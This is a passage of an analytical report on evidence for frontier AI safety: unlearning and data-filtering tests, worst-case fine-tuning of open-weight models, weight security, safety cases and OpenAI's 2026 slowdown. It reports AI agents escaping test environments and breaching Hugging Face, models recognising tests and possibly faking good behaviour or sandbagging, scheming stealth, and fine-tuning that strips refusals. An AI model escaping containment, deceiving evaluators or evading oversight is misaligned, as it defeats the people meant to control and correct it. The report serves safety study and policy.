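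Developers have responded by cutting models off from the internet. OpenAI, which had already held back GPT-6.1 Astra, says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now considers it responsible to train its most capable models with no live internet access. It puts several layers of isolation around the training and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. It also monitors the models, because the Hugging Face incident showed that it could not rely on isolation alone.

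However, isolation makes the propensity problem harder. A model without a real internet connection needs a simulated one, and Astra could already find mistakes in the Institute's simulation. A developer can recover some realism by replaying past work, as OpenAI does with Codex, but it can't replay a situation that has never occurred. It should still contain the model first and accept weaker evidence about its conduct, because it doesn't yet know whether the model is safe to connect. The developer then needs to argue that the test itself is safe. That argument has to rest on containment and monitoring, because the model's good behaviour hasn't been established yet.

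## Checking safeguards that remove the capability or limit access to it

A developer can try to make sure that the model lacks the dangerous knowledge, or that dangerous people can't reach the model. Neither safeguard depends on the model refusing requests or on classifiers that check its replies, so red-teaming those reveals little about whether either safeguard works.

### Removing the knowledge

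Developers can filter the training data by deleting texts on a dangerous subject before training starts, or they can train the model on everything and then try to remove the knowledge, which is called unlearning. Unlearning is more convenient because developers can apply it to a finished model, while fixing a mistake in filtering requires repeating the most expensive part of training.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, gives two reasons why filtering can't be the only safeguard. First, it hinders beneficial uses, since people who develop vaccines or defend networks need much of the knowledge it removes. Second, a model may piece together dangerous knowledge from texts that are harmless on their own.

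Removing a capability and limiting access to it can both produce a model that does badly on questions about the subject. A low score therefore doesn't show whether the model has lost the knowledge or merely stopped showing it. But according to *K-Bench* (2026), unlearning methods that change a model's weights rely on the assumption that answers to test questions are enough to show what knowledge is left.

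*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) describes a way to test whether unlearning removes facts from a model's weights or only hides them. The test uses facts that can't be worked out from one another, such as the years of historical events. After unlearning, Deeb and Roger retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. Retraining couldn't have taught the model the remaining facts, so any it recovered must still have been in the weights. With all three unlearning methods they tried, accuracy on those facts returned to at least 88% of its original level.

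That result applies to facts the models had learned in their main training. Deeb and Roger also found that tests that teach a model new facts and then remove them may make unlearning look more robust than it is.

### Comparing with a model that never knew

A more common check measures how much further training a model needs before it regains the lost ability. Deeb and Roger point out that this number means little by itself, because any model can learn a subject from scratch with enough training. The developer also needs a control, a similar model that never had the knowledge. If the treated model learns the subject faster than the control, it probably still had some of the knowledge.

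In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) made this comparison with small models trained on Wikipedia, trying to remove the models' knowledge of biology. They also tested their own method, which steers what the model learns from biology texts into a reserved part of the network and deletes that part after training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) ran a similar test with medicine. Besides filtering, they repeatedly trained the model to get worse at predicting medical text. The table shows how many tokens of text on the subject each model needed to catch up with one trained on all the data.

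| Method | Biology (Shilov and colleagues) | Medicine (Glarou and Jaggi, largest model) |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 13 million | – |
| Filtering whole documents | 85–92 million | 0.10 million |
| Filtering, then unlearning | – | 0.15 million |
| Filtering individual tokens | – | 0.23 million |
| The researchers' own method | 92 million | 2.09 million |

In the biology experiment, the unlearned model needed about a seventh as much text as the most strictly filtered model, so unlearning had hidden much of the knowledge rather than removed it. The amount of text the filtered models needed differs by a factor of more than 800 between the two studies, so a model's amount is useless without a control from the same experiment.

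A model's behaviour straight after unlearning doesn't predict how much it will recover either. *UNO* (2025) compared unlearned image generators with controls retrained without the forgotten images. Every unlearned model recovered less than the control on pictures of handwritten digits but more on photographs of faces.

### Deep Ignorance and its successors

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the most extensive test so far of filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) from scratch. The stricter of their two filters deleted every document containing at least two terms from a list drawn from papers on dangerous biology. This removed about 8% of the documents in the main training set, and models trained on the remaining data showed no noticeable loss of ability in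 other subjects.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back with up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by the best methods applied after training. Even harmless training on Wikipedia articles quickly undid one of those methods, which scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous topics, but it had no effect on what the filtered models knew about the dangerous subject.

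Filtering didn't stop the models from using a passage in the prompt that contained the answer, such as one a search tool might return. Adding the scrambling method did stop this, but none of the defences withstood further training combined with supplied passages.

The study's models were also weak by current standards, and the researchers tested them with multiple-choice questions about harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original question set, so the researchers removed questions that a model could guess.

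O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms. Each attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They think the attacker's main difficulty may be finding good training text, since the harmless documents and questions they used cost more than $200,000 to make. A state with its own weapons scientists might not have that difficulty.

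Later studies tried to make filtering more precise or harder to reverse. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A model trained on unfiltered data needed only about 1/7,000 of the computing power to match their largest token-filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, at predicting medical text. To match a document-filtered model, it needed about 1/30. Token filtering also withstood further training ten times as well as a leading unlearning method.

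Glarou and Jaggi's largest model needed 20 times as much medical text to catch up as a model that had only been filtered. That was still just 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the text it was originally trained on. When they continued the attack, the model resisted medical exam questions no better than one with token filtering. Their method may simply make learning harder, so the model's slowness isn't evidence that it knows less than the control.

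### A challenge to the relearning test

How fast a model learns can also depend on things unrelated to what it knows. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retrained two of the models from Deep Ignorance on biology questions. After 293 updates, the filtered model answered 58.5% of its training questions correctly and the unfiltered one 68.9%. They then made a change to the filtered model's weights that took little compute and left all its answers the same but altered how it learned. With this change, the filtered model reached 69.3%. An opposite change made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the original filtered one.

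Rosati and colleagues suggest that filtering may offer little or no resistance once such changes are considered. I think their experiment supports a narrower claim. On questions left out of the retraining, the filtered model scored 54% after it was altered, still below the unfiltered model's 60%, though results varied between the three runs. The attack was also far shorter than the 10,000 steps in the original study, and Rosati and colleagues limit their conclusion about these models to their own runs and budget.

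A developer can't rely on one standard attack. It should try several kinds of further training on both the treated model and the control, and compare the shortest time each model takes to gain the capability. It should then state how much computing power and relevant text an attacker would need, rather than claim that the knowledge is gone.

### When the developer publishes the weights

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it on their own computers, without the developer's classifiers, monitoring or account checks. They can also train it further, and the developer can't recall the copies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore advises developers to assess the whole range of versions other people could make, not only the one they release.

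Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI used training to make the larger one as dangerous as it could (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The company assumed a technically skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could improve the model but couldn't build an equally good one from scratch.

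The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained it on biology tasks, giving it a web browser to use, and separately on 264 hacking challenges.

- In biology, the resulting model did worse than OpenAI's o3 on every one of the company's own tests except one, where it was a point ahead. Four outside tests put the two about level on average.
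- In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. No version could break into the simulated networks without hints.

OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold in both fields. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its Safety Advisory Group, an internal review body, concluded that the retrained model was also below that threshold.

This is an inability argument about the most dangerous version of the model that OpenAI could produce, so it shares the weaknesses of all such arguments. Wallace and colleagues say that they had limited training data and simple software tools, and that they didn't try restoring the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out. A real attacker might have better data and tools, and might restore those texts.

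They also compared gpt-oss with other companies' open models and found that it added little to what was already available. They hadn't trained those models to be dangerous in the same way, so they probably underestimated their capabilities. They warn against relying on such comparisons alone, because a series of releases that each add a little could eventually make a highly dangerous model public.

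The study also shows the limits of partial filtering. OpenAI had roughly halved the training text from several biology sources, but gpt-oss still did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. Shilov and colleagues similarly found that filtering lost much of its effect when even a small share of the unwanted text got through.

Few developers seem to have followed OpenAI's example. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such tests before release, though it may have missed recent ones. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls these tests a necessary step before publishing weights, and reports that existing safeguards typically fail against the range of changes people can make. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*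 says that nobody yet knows how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously.

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can repeat the tests as methods improve, but it can't restrict the model in response to the results. The safety margin at release therefore has to cover years of improvement in other people's methods. A model that has already shown a dangerous capability has no such margin unless the developer can remove the capability and show that it stays removed.

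### Verifying who has access

A developer can instead keep the capability and offer it only to people it has vetted, as OpenAI does with GPT-6 Astra's strongest cyber functions. The developer then has to verify several claims, each with its own test.

| What must be true | How it could be false | How a developer could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Users are who they say they are and have a legitimate need | Someone forges an identity, or a real researcher has bad intentions | Have testers apply with false identities and cover stories |
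| Partner organisations control their own users | A partner passes access to unvetted staff or customers, or forgets to remove people who leave | Compare the partner's list of users with actual use |
| The vetted person is the one using the account | Someone steals a password or shares an access key | Simulate a stolen account and measure how long the developer takes to notice |
| Ordinary accounts can't reach the restricted functions | A software mistake gives them the wrong level of access | Have testers try from ordinary accounts and through every product that contains the model |

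The number of people with access matters as much as the quality of the checks. Suppose a developer approves 200 organisations with 50 users each, and criminals take over one account in a thousand every year. Ten outsiders a year would get the capability, even if every approved user were honest.

Testing with false applications has the same statistical limits as testing for jailbreaks. If reviewers reject all 300 false applications in a test, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that they would accept no more than about 1% of such applications, provided that real impostors are no better at deceiving them than the testers. These tests also miss qualified scientists who apply honestly and later misuse the model. To catch them, the developer has to keep monitoring vetted users, even if it allows them requests that it would block for everyone else.

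Developers can also combine restricting access with removing knowledge. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) proposes a model with a general core and separate modules for particular capabilities, which the developer can switch on for some users and off for others. Someone who stole the complete model would get every module. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving a filtered model a database of sensitive knowledge only when it is working for trusted users. A developer using either approach has to show that the model lacks the capability without the module or database, and that the system never makes either available to the wrong person.

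### Why the weights must stay secure

An attacker who steals a model's weights can run it without classifiers or identity checks, just like someone who downloads an open-weight model. The stolen model's refusals remain at first, but the attacker can train them away, as Wallace and colleagues did with gpt-oss. Any argument based on these safeguards therefore depends on the claim that nobody has stolen the weights or will steal them. Removing the capability is the main exception, because it could still slow an attacker after a theft.

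A developer of a hosted model therefore also needs worst-case tests like those on gpt-oss, to judge how strong its security has to be. The strength needed also depends on who might try to steal the model. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025), a talk by METR's policy director, describes a scale of security levels from the research organisation RAND that has influenced many companies' policies. The lower levels correspond to normal commercial practice. The third, SL3, is meant to stop hacking groups that don't work for a state, and higher levels are aimed at states. Painter says that people disagree about whether a company can keep a determined state out, or for how long. Security also takes staff away from research. One person at a company with about 30 employees told him that meeting the requirements might mean stopping all other work.

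A developer can provide evidence about whether particular kinds of thief could steal its model's weights, though it can't prove that nobody will. Outside experts can try to break in, from the internet and with the access of an ordinary employee. The developer can also report how many people and automated systems are able to copy the weights, and have an independent auditor confirm the number. That number should include AI agents, because OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in 2026.

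Testers can directly check limits on how fast data can leave the system, such as those Anthropic uses. As a hypothetical example, if the weights take up one terabyte and no more than 50 gigabytes a day can leave unnoticed, a thief would need 20 days to copy them undetected. Testers could try to smuggle out a dummy file of the same size and see whether the security team stops them before they finish. They should also look for ways around the limit, such as copying the weights from a backup or a partner's data centre.

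The absence of known thefts is weak evidence that a model's weights are secure, because a competent thief would try not to be noticed and would copy the weights, leaving the originals in place. Publishing full details of the defences could help attackers, so a developer may have to show its strongest evidence to outside reviewers in confidence and publish only the reviewers' conclusions, including which kinds of thief they think the defences would stop.

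## Writing the safety argument and having it reviewed

By the time a developer decides whether to release a model, it may have red-team results, an estimate of the remaining risk, tests of the model's conduct and an audit of who can copy its weights. Each covers only part of the claim that the model is safe to use and depends on assumptions that the people who ran the other tests may not know about. A safety case joins them in one document, which Buhl and colleagues describe as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting.

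### A claim tree

The author of a safety case starts with one broad claim and splits it into narrower ones until each is narrow enough for evidence to support it. Whatever the author takes for granted along the way is an assumption, and writing it down lets a reviewer attack it. Clymer and colleagues end their plan for testing safeguards against novices with a tree of this kind. In shortened form, it looks like this:

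- 1. With its safeguards, the AI assistant adds no more than an agreed amount of expected harm.
  - 1.1. The only way it could add more is by helping novices along one known route to harm. *Evidence: experts' reading of the capability tests.*
  - 1.2. While the safeguards and procedures stay in place, help along that route keeps the risk below the limit.
    - 1.2.1. The developer will fix any serious weakness within a month of finding it. *Evidence: written procedures.*
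    - 1.2.2. The tests don't make the safeguards look stronger than they are.
      - a. The test requests represent what novices would need. *Evidence: expert judgment.*
      - b. The safeguards in the test are no stronger than those in service. *Evidence: a comparison of the two set-ups.*
      - c. The testers are at least as skilled, equipped and motivated as novices. *Evidence: hiring records and terms of pay.*
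      - d. The model behaves in the tests as it does in use. *Evidence: reasons to think it isn't faking.*
    - 1.2.3. The risk would stay below the limit for the next month even if the safeguards suddenly failed. *Evidence: the uplift model.*
  - 1.3. The safeguards stay in place for as long as the assistant is in use. *Evidence: written commitments.*

Every claim in the tree depends on all the claims under it, and eight claims rest directly on evidence. If a reviewer were 95% sure of each of these eight, and the claims were independent, the chance that all eight were true would be 0.95^8, or about 66%. The assistant might still be safe if one of them were false, but the argument would no longer show that it is.

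Suppose the false assumption is that the assistant can't cause large-scale harm by itself. Claim 1.1 depends on it, because a model that could act alone would have a second route to harm. Claim 1.2.2d also depends on it, since Clymer and colleagues argue that rare misbehaviour matters little in a model that can't do much damage unaided. A developer couldn't make that assumption about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI judged able to attack hardened systems with little or no human guidance. For such a model, claim 1.1 would fail, and so would the top claim, even if the red team had measured the danger from novices perfectly. The developer would have to add a branch about the model's own conduct.

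Other failures are easier to repair. In the earlier worked example, attackers with a universal jailbreak could finish in 21 days. Claim 1.2.3 might then fail, but the developer could try to restore it by promising to respond within a week.

A tree also shows where the evidence is weak. In the full version by Clymer and colleagues, the choice of requests, the assumptions of the uplift model and most of its inputs rest on expert assessment, so a reviewer should ask who the experts were and how they reached their views. Part of the evidence for claim 1.2.2d, written in 2025, was that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. This is much less convincing now that models often recognise tests.

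### Which arguments survive a dangerous capability

The 2024 paper *Safety Cases* sorted safety arguments into inability, control, trustworthiness and deference. Inability can no longer support the top claim for a model with dangerous capabilities, but it still appears in lower-level claims. Claim 1.1 is partly an inability claim, and so is the statement that models can't fake good behaviour.

The tree relies mainly on control, since the argument is mostly about what safeguards prevent. A branch on the model's own conduct could also rely on control, with monitoring and isolation as evidence, or it could rely on trustworthiness. OpenAI says it relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, and that alignment and system-level controls become more important as the model gains access to more of the world. That order makes sense, but it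 means relying more on trustworthiness, for which the evidence is weaker, when a mistake could affect more people.

Deferring to AI advisers has to wait until someone has shown that they are trustworthy. OpenAI already relies on AI in a milder way, by using its strongest models to test its isolation. Their failure to break out counts as evidence for the isolation only if they were really trying, so the control argument depends on an assumption about the models being contained.

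### An outside review of Google DeepMind's case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published one of the most explicit safety cases so far. It argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. The company reasoned that a scheming model would need both situational awareness (knowledge of what it is and where it is running) and the stealth of the most skilled humans, and that tests showed Gemini lacked at least one of these.

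*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports an external review of this argument. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. They used Assurance 2.0, a safety engineering method meant to remove any credible doubt that could change the conclusion. Google DeepMind clarified the top claim before the review began and could comment on a draft, but the reviewers otherwise worked from published documents.

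1. Each reviewer read the case alone and listed concerns, to avoid being swayed by the others.
2. The team checked the scope and logic of the argument, recording "defeaters", which are reasons a step might not hold.
3. It worked out its own routes to severe harm before comparing them with the developer's.
4. It asked of each piece of evidence whether one would expect it more if the claim were true than if it were false.
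5. It wrote "counter-cases", structured arguments that the safety case was inadequate.

The reviewers found many of the gaps before they reached the test results. The case did not define severe harm, so they had to write their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. The case covered "internal deployment" without specifying whether that meant a few research teams or Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom work on Android, Chrome and Search. It was also unclear whether the claim covered the language model alone or the model with tools, memory and other software. The case didn't specify what would make the argument stop being valid, even though it depended on Gemini lacking certain abilities, and Google DeepMind was improving some of them because they also make a product useful.

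The reviewers then challenged the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Both changes went through ordinary channels and ordinary controls failed to stop them, so nobody needed to hide anything.

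These examples weaken the claim that normal oversight prevents severe harm, but they don't refute the whole argument. Both were accidents. To cause such an outage deliberately, a model would still have to get a harmful change past review, though the accidents suggest that this may take less skill than Google DeepMind assumed. Knight Capital's loss was also below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so only the CrowdStrike outage meets their definition.

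Barrett and colleagues concluded that the test results moderately supported the narrow claim that Gemini did badly on these particular stealth tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. They reached the same two verdicts on situational awareness. They were also concerned that Google DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence in this way found it a useful discipline, but the scores themselves did not help much.

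The reviewers judged the safety case by the standard for a deployment decision, though they could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used it to make one or meant it as research. Some of their criticism may therefore be harsher than the paper deserved. They praise the company for publishing the argument and its tests, and regard the gaps as typical of the field.

Safety cases for dangerous models will face the same problems with more at stake. An inability case is the simplest type, and this one still didn't define its system, users or harm. A case for a dangerous model has to define all three and describe the safeguards, including the people who respond to alerts. One of the counter-cases is that human oversight is a weak support, because AI systems can produce more work than people can review, and because reviewers get tired of alerts or come to trust the machine. Google DeepMind used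 oversight to argue that a scheming model would need great stealth. A developer whose model has that stealth would need to show that oversight still catches it.

The four person-months of work are also a problem for companies that release a new model every few weeks, and they covered only one round of criticism. Barrett and colleagues suggest that reviewers in close contact with a developer could reject a case early because of its scope alone, and ask for what is missing before spending more time on it.

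### Have AI safety cases left safety engineering behind?

British nuclear engineers adopted safety cases formally in 1965, and other industries followed. Advocates of AI safety cases often cite this record. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers have borrowed the name without most of the method. If so, they argue, the record of aviation and nuclear power is no reason to expect safety cases to work for AI.

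Their main complaint is that most AI safety cases start too late. In established practice, engineers begin a safety case when they begin the design and maintain it until they retire the system. They list what could go wrong, decide how much risk is acceptable and change the design to reduce it. In most AI safety cases, developers start with a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because testers found no serious problem. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers make throughout development. Tests such as bird strikes are only one step in that process. For an AI model, the equivalent decisions might include changing the training data to limit its knowledge of weapons, or not building a model whose reasoning people can't follow.

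Feakins and colleagues also find mistakes in how AI researchers use the method. In the template by Goemans and colleagues for cyberattacks, the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of attack is backed by evidence, but no argument explains why the evidence supports it. Some researchers have proposed that reviewers read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues reply that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, and that authorities including the British Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. They also object to a suggestion that arguments from an organisation's culture and training matter only for less capable systems, since a more capable and less understood system would seem to need a careful organisation more.

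They want to avoid "paper safety", where the document exists to confirm a decision already made. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has made a similar criticism of AI safety cases. He thinks they make people reason worse, and would rather developers concentrated on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case does collect evidence about risk throughout development, so Greenblatt's objection applies to the version AI companies have adopted. They give the same answer to Bowen and colleagues, who worry that a developer could stop testing once it had one convincing argument.

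The work they criticise already addresses part of their objection. Clymer and colleagues call a safety case an ongoing process rather than a one-time certification, and their hypothetical developer keeps attacking its own safeguards after release. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues, among others, briefly discuss the whole life of a system. AI researchers can also reply that an engineer can usually explain why a thicker fan blade survives a bird strike, but nobody can yet explain in the same way which training decision makes a model honest. Until someone can, even a developer that documents every decision may have to rely on tests of the finished model.

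That explains well why AI safety cases rely so heavily on testing, but they should still cover development. A developer can record and defend its choices about how to filter training data, how to isolate a model during training and who may approve the next stage, however little it understands the model's internal workings. Barrett and colleagues reached a similar view from the Google DeepMind case. One of their counter-cases is that tests of a product can't justify deploying a system capable of severe harm without evidence about the processes and organisation that produced it.

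### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

A safety case written for release comes too late if the model can do harm before then, as in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI called "an aspirational north star". The company doubted that safety cases for AI could soon be as rigorous as those for aviation, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

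The proposal covers technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of incidents. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* sets out many of the details:

- Alignment: developers check the training tasks, using AI agents and people, so that they don't reward cheating. They track how often models recognise tests and set levels at which this blocks further progress. Automated graders don't see the model's written reasoning, so that training doesn't teach it to hide its intentions.
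- Containment: developers repeatedly attack their own isolated environments with partly trained versions of the model, and also attack every service the model could touch during training.
- Monitoring: a live system looks for harmful actions, alerts someone on call and can pause the run automatically. Developers store records of what agents did in a form that nobody can edit later.

These guidelines apply to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment. They answer part of the complaint from Feakins and colleagues because they move the argument into development, where the developer can still change the model. But a list of good practices becomes a safety case only when someone argues that following them keeps the remaining risk below a stated limit. The containment test also needs a safety argument, since it encourages a capable model to look for a way out. OpenAI recognises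 this and requires a safety analysis for the use of such models.

thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubted whether the proposal would be enough but thought it would be "miles ahead" of current practice if OpenAI fully implemented it. By 18 November, OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance from research to internal use and then to release. Its Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

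InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have since suggested extending the idea to the whole industry. Companies would have to prove they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass an agreed capability limit. For the first limit, the proof would focus on whether people can still monitor what the model does. OpenAI would set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become more dangerous without passing a limit based on perplexity alone, which is a reason to combine it with other tests, as OpenAI proposes. The proposal leaves open who would enforce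 the limits.

### Who can check the case, and who can stop a release

A developer that writes and approves its own safety case has a strong incentive to find it convincing. Outside reviewers have less of an incentive, but they usually see less of the evidence and can't act on what they find.

| Who reviews | Access | Independence | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff and board | Potentially everything | Little, since the company gains from a release | Full, as when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra |
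| Testers whom the developer invites | From a few days with a model to months inside the company | The developer chooses them and agrees the terms | None, though they may be able to publish criticism |
| Government institutes | Models before release, sometimes with classifiers switched off, under voluntary agreements | No commercial stake, but they need the developer's cooperation | None under those agreements |
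| Independent auditors | Whatever a law or contract gives them | Depends on who selects and pays them | Only if a law or contract makes release depend on their verdict |

The second row covers very different arrangements. Apollo Research had three days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release. Under agreements that OpenAI signed in November 2026 with Apollo and three other organisations, six people from Apollo will work inside the company for four months. thezvi quotes the terms, which allow assessors to see partly trained models, source code, training data and monitoring systems where their evaluation needs them. Apollo will examine four claims:

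1. Training did not reward models for subverting their developer.
2. Demanding tests don't provoke subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model did attempt it, its reasoning would give it away.

This is close to a branch of a safety case, with an outsider checking it. The third claim is only as good as the fourth, because if the monitors can't detect a model's intentions, the absence of recorded attempts is much weaker evidence.

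OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its published reports, including evidence behind a conclusion, but can't ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something, and explain how the gaps limit its conclusions. Thezvi welcomes the agreements and the choice of assessors, but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's September promise to embed evaluators with the same access as employees.

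Even if reviewers get better access, it is still unclear who they should be. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that one developer's blueprint for regulation assumes a new industry of private assessors. The Institute suggests that a government body could do the work faster and more independently, since there are only about five leading AI companies. It also thinks that much depends on liability for severe harm, because liability would give the other duties consequences. The blueprint states this liability only as a principle. An auditor with no power over a release may still influence it if ignoring the audit would expose the company to large damages in court.

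Confidentiality makes independent review harder but not impossible. Barrett and colleagues recommend that a developer who can't publish some evidence should say that it exists, explain its role in the argument and show it to trusted reviewers under controlled conditions.

### What the law requires as evidence

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Its heaviest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, decide whether their safeguards are adequate and use outside parties to check them. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

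The law doesn't specify what the safeguards must achieve, and no official has to approve the evidence before release. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation, such as when a company breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. A company therefore takes less legal risk by following a modest framework than by breaking an ambitious one.

The main duties in New York's RAISE Act don't apply until the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's approach of published frameworks and incident reports. Illinois has its own measure, SB 315. A developer has to check the current text in each state, because a law can change even before it takes effect, as New York's did.

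The European Union's AI Act requires more. A company that offers a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" must evaluate it using state-of-the-art methods, carry out and document adversarial testing, and assess and reduce the risks. It must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, fine the company, and require it to restrict or withdraw the model.

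The Act doesn't use the term "safety case", but the EU's Code of Practice comes close to requiring one. Companies can sign the Code voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. A company that signs its safety chapter agrees to give the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model, normally before release. In the report, the company must justify accepting the remaining risks, state the safety margins and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Signatories must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

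OpenAI applies its *Frontier Governance Framework* to models it has released and, in some cases, to models only its staff use, where the concern is that a model might get around human oversight. Neither the Californian nor the European rules specify how many hours of red-teaming are enough or what failure rate is too high, so the company still proposes its own standard of acceptable risk. In Europe, however, an official who finds the justification inadequate can now take action.

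## Deciding on release and checking again afterwards

Officials can order a model off the market, but the developer first decides whether to release it, often while some tests are unfinished and others have conflicting results. The developer can release the model to everyone, release it to no one, or choose an option in between.

| Decision | What the developer needs to show | What can still go wrong |
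|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | With ordinary accounts and the usual safeguards, the remaining risk is below the developer's limit | Someone finds a new way past the safeguards |
| Release in part | The same for the functions everyone gets, and that only vetted people can reach the rest | A vetted customer misuses the model or loses control of an account |
| Withhold from customers | Serious doubt that a release would be safe | The model causes harm inside the company, or someone steals it |
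| Stop training | Serious doubt that the developer can contain the model as training continues | Staff go on using versions that already exist |

A company can justify withholding a model or stopping its training because of doubts about safety, but it needs evidence to restart. If it stops without writing down which results would let it resume, outsiders can't tell whether it later resumed because the evidence improved or because waiting had become too expensive.

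A partial release makes sense when the evidence is uneven, for instance when a developer has tested a model's ordinary coding help thoroughly but its hacking ability much less. It also lets the developer learn from real use. However, vetted security defenders rarely try to break the safeguards, so a month without incidents among them is little evidence of what would happen if the public had access.

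### OpenAI slows down

Between July and the end of September 2026, OpenAI stopped some of its training, released one model in part and withheld another. These measures began after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped using its leading models in research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then reviewed the work item by item to decide what could safely resume. OpenAI also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.

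On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" threshold in cybersecurity. It had concluded this only the night before, from a few days of test results and expert opinion. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring every use of the model with tools. Eleven days later, much of that work was still on hold, and the company was moving safety research to the new, more secure systems first.

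Axios suggested in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* that this might be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk. The Next Web pointed out in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* that OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments at least three times in the preceding three weeks, and doubted that the slowdown would survive commercial pressure.

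OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer than the rest. It said it first wanted to use smaller runs to study the model's behaviour, check the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. It restarted the large run on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements. OpenAI had described the kinds of evidence it wanted, but had not said what result would be good enough.

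### The partial release of Astra

By 1 September, OpenAI had stronger evidence of what Astra could do. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the material in training. So it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. During this test, Astra also found two flaws that nobody had reported and used them in an attack. OpenAI designated the model "Critical" based on these results and the experts' exploits.

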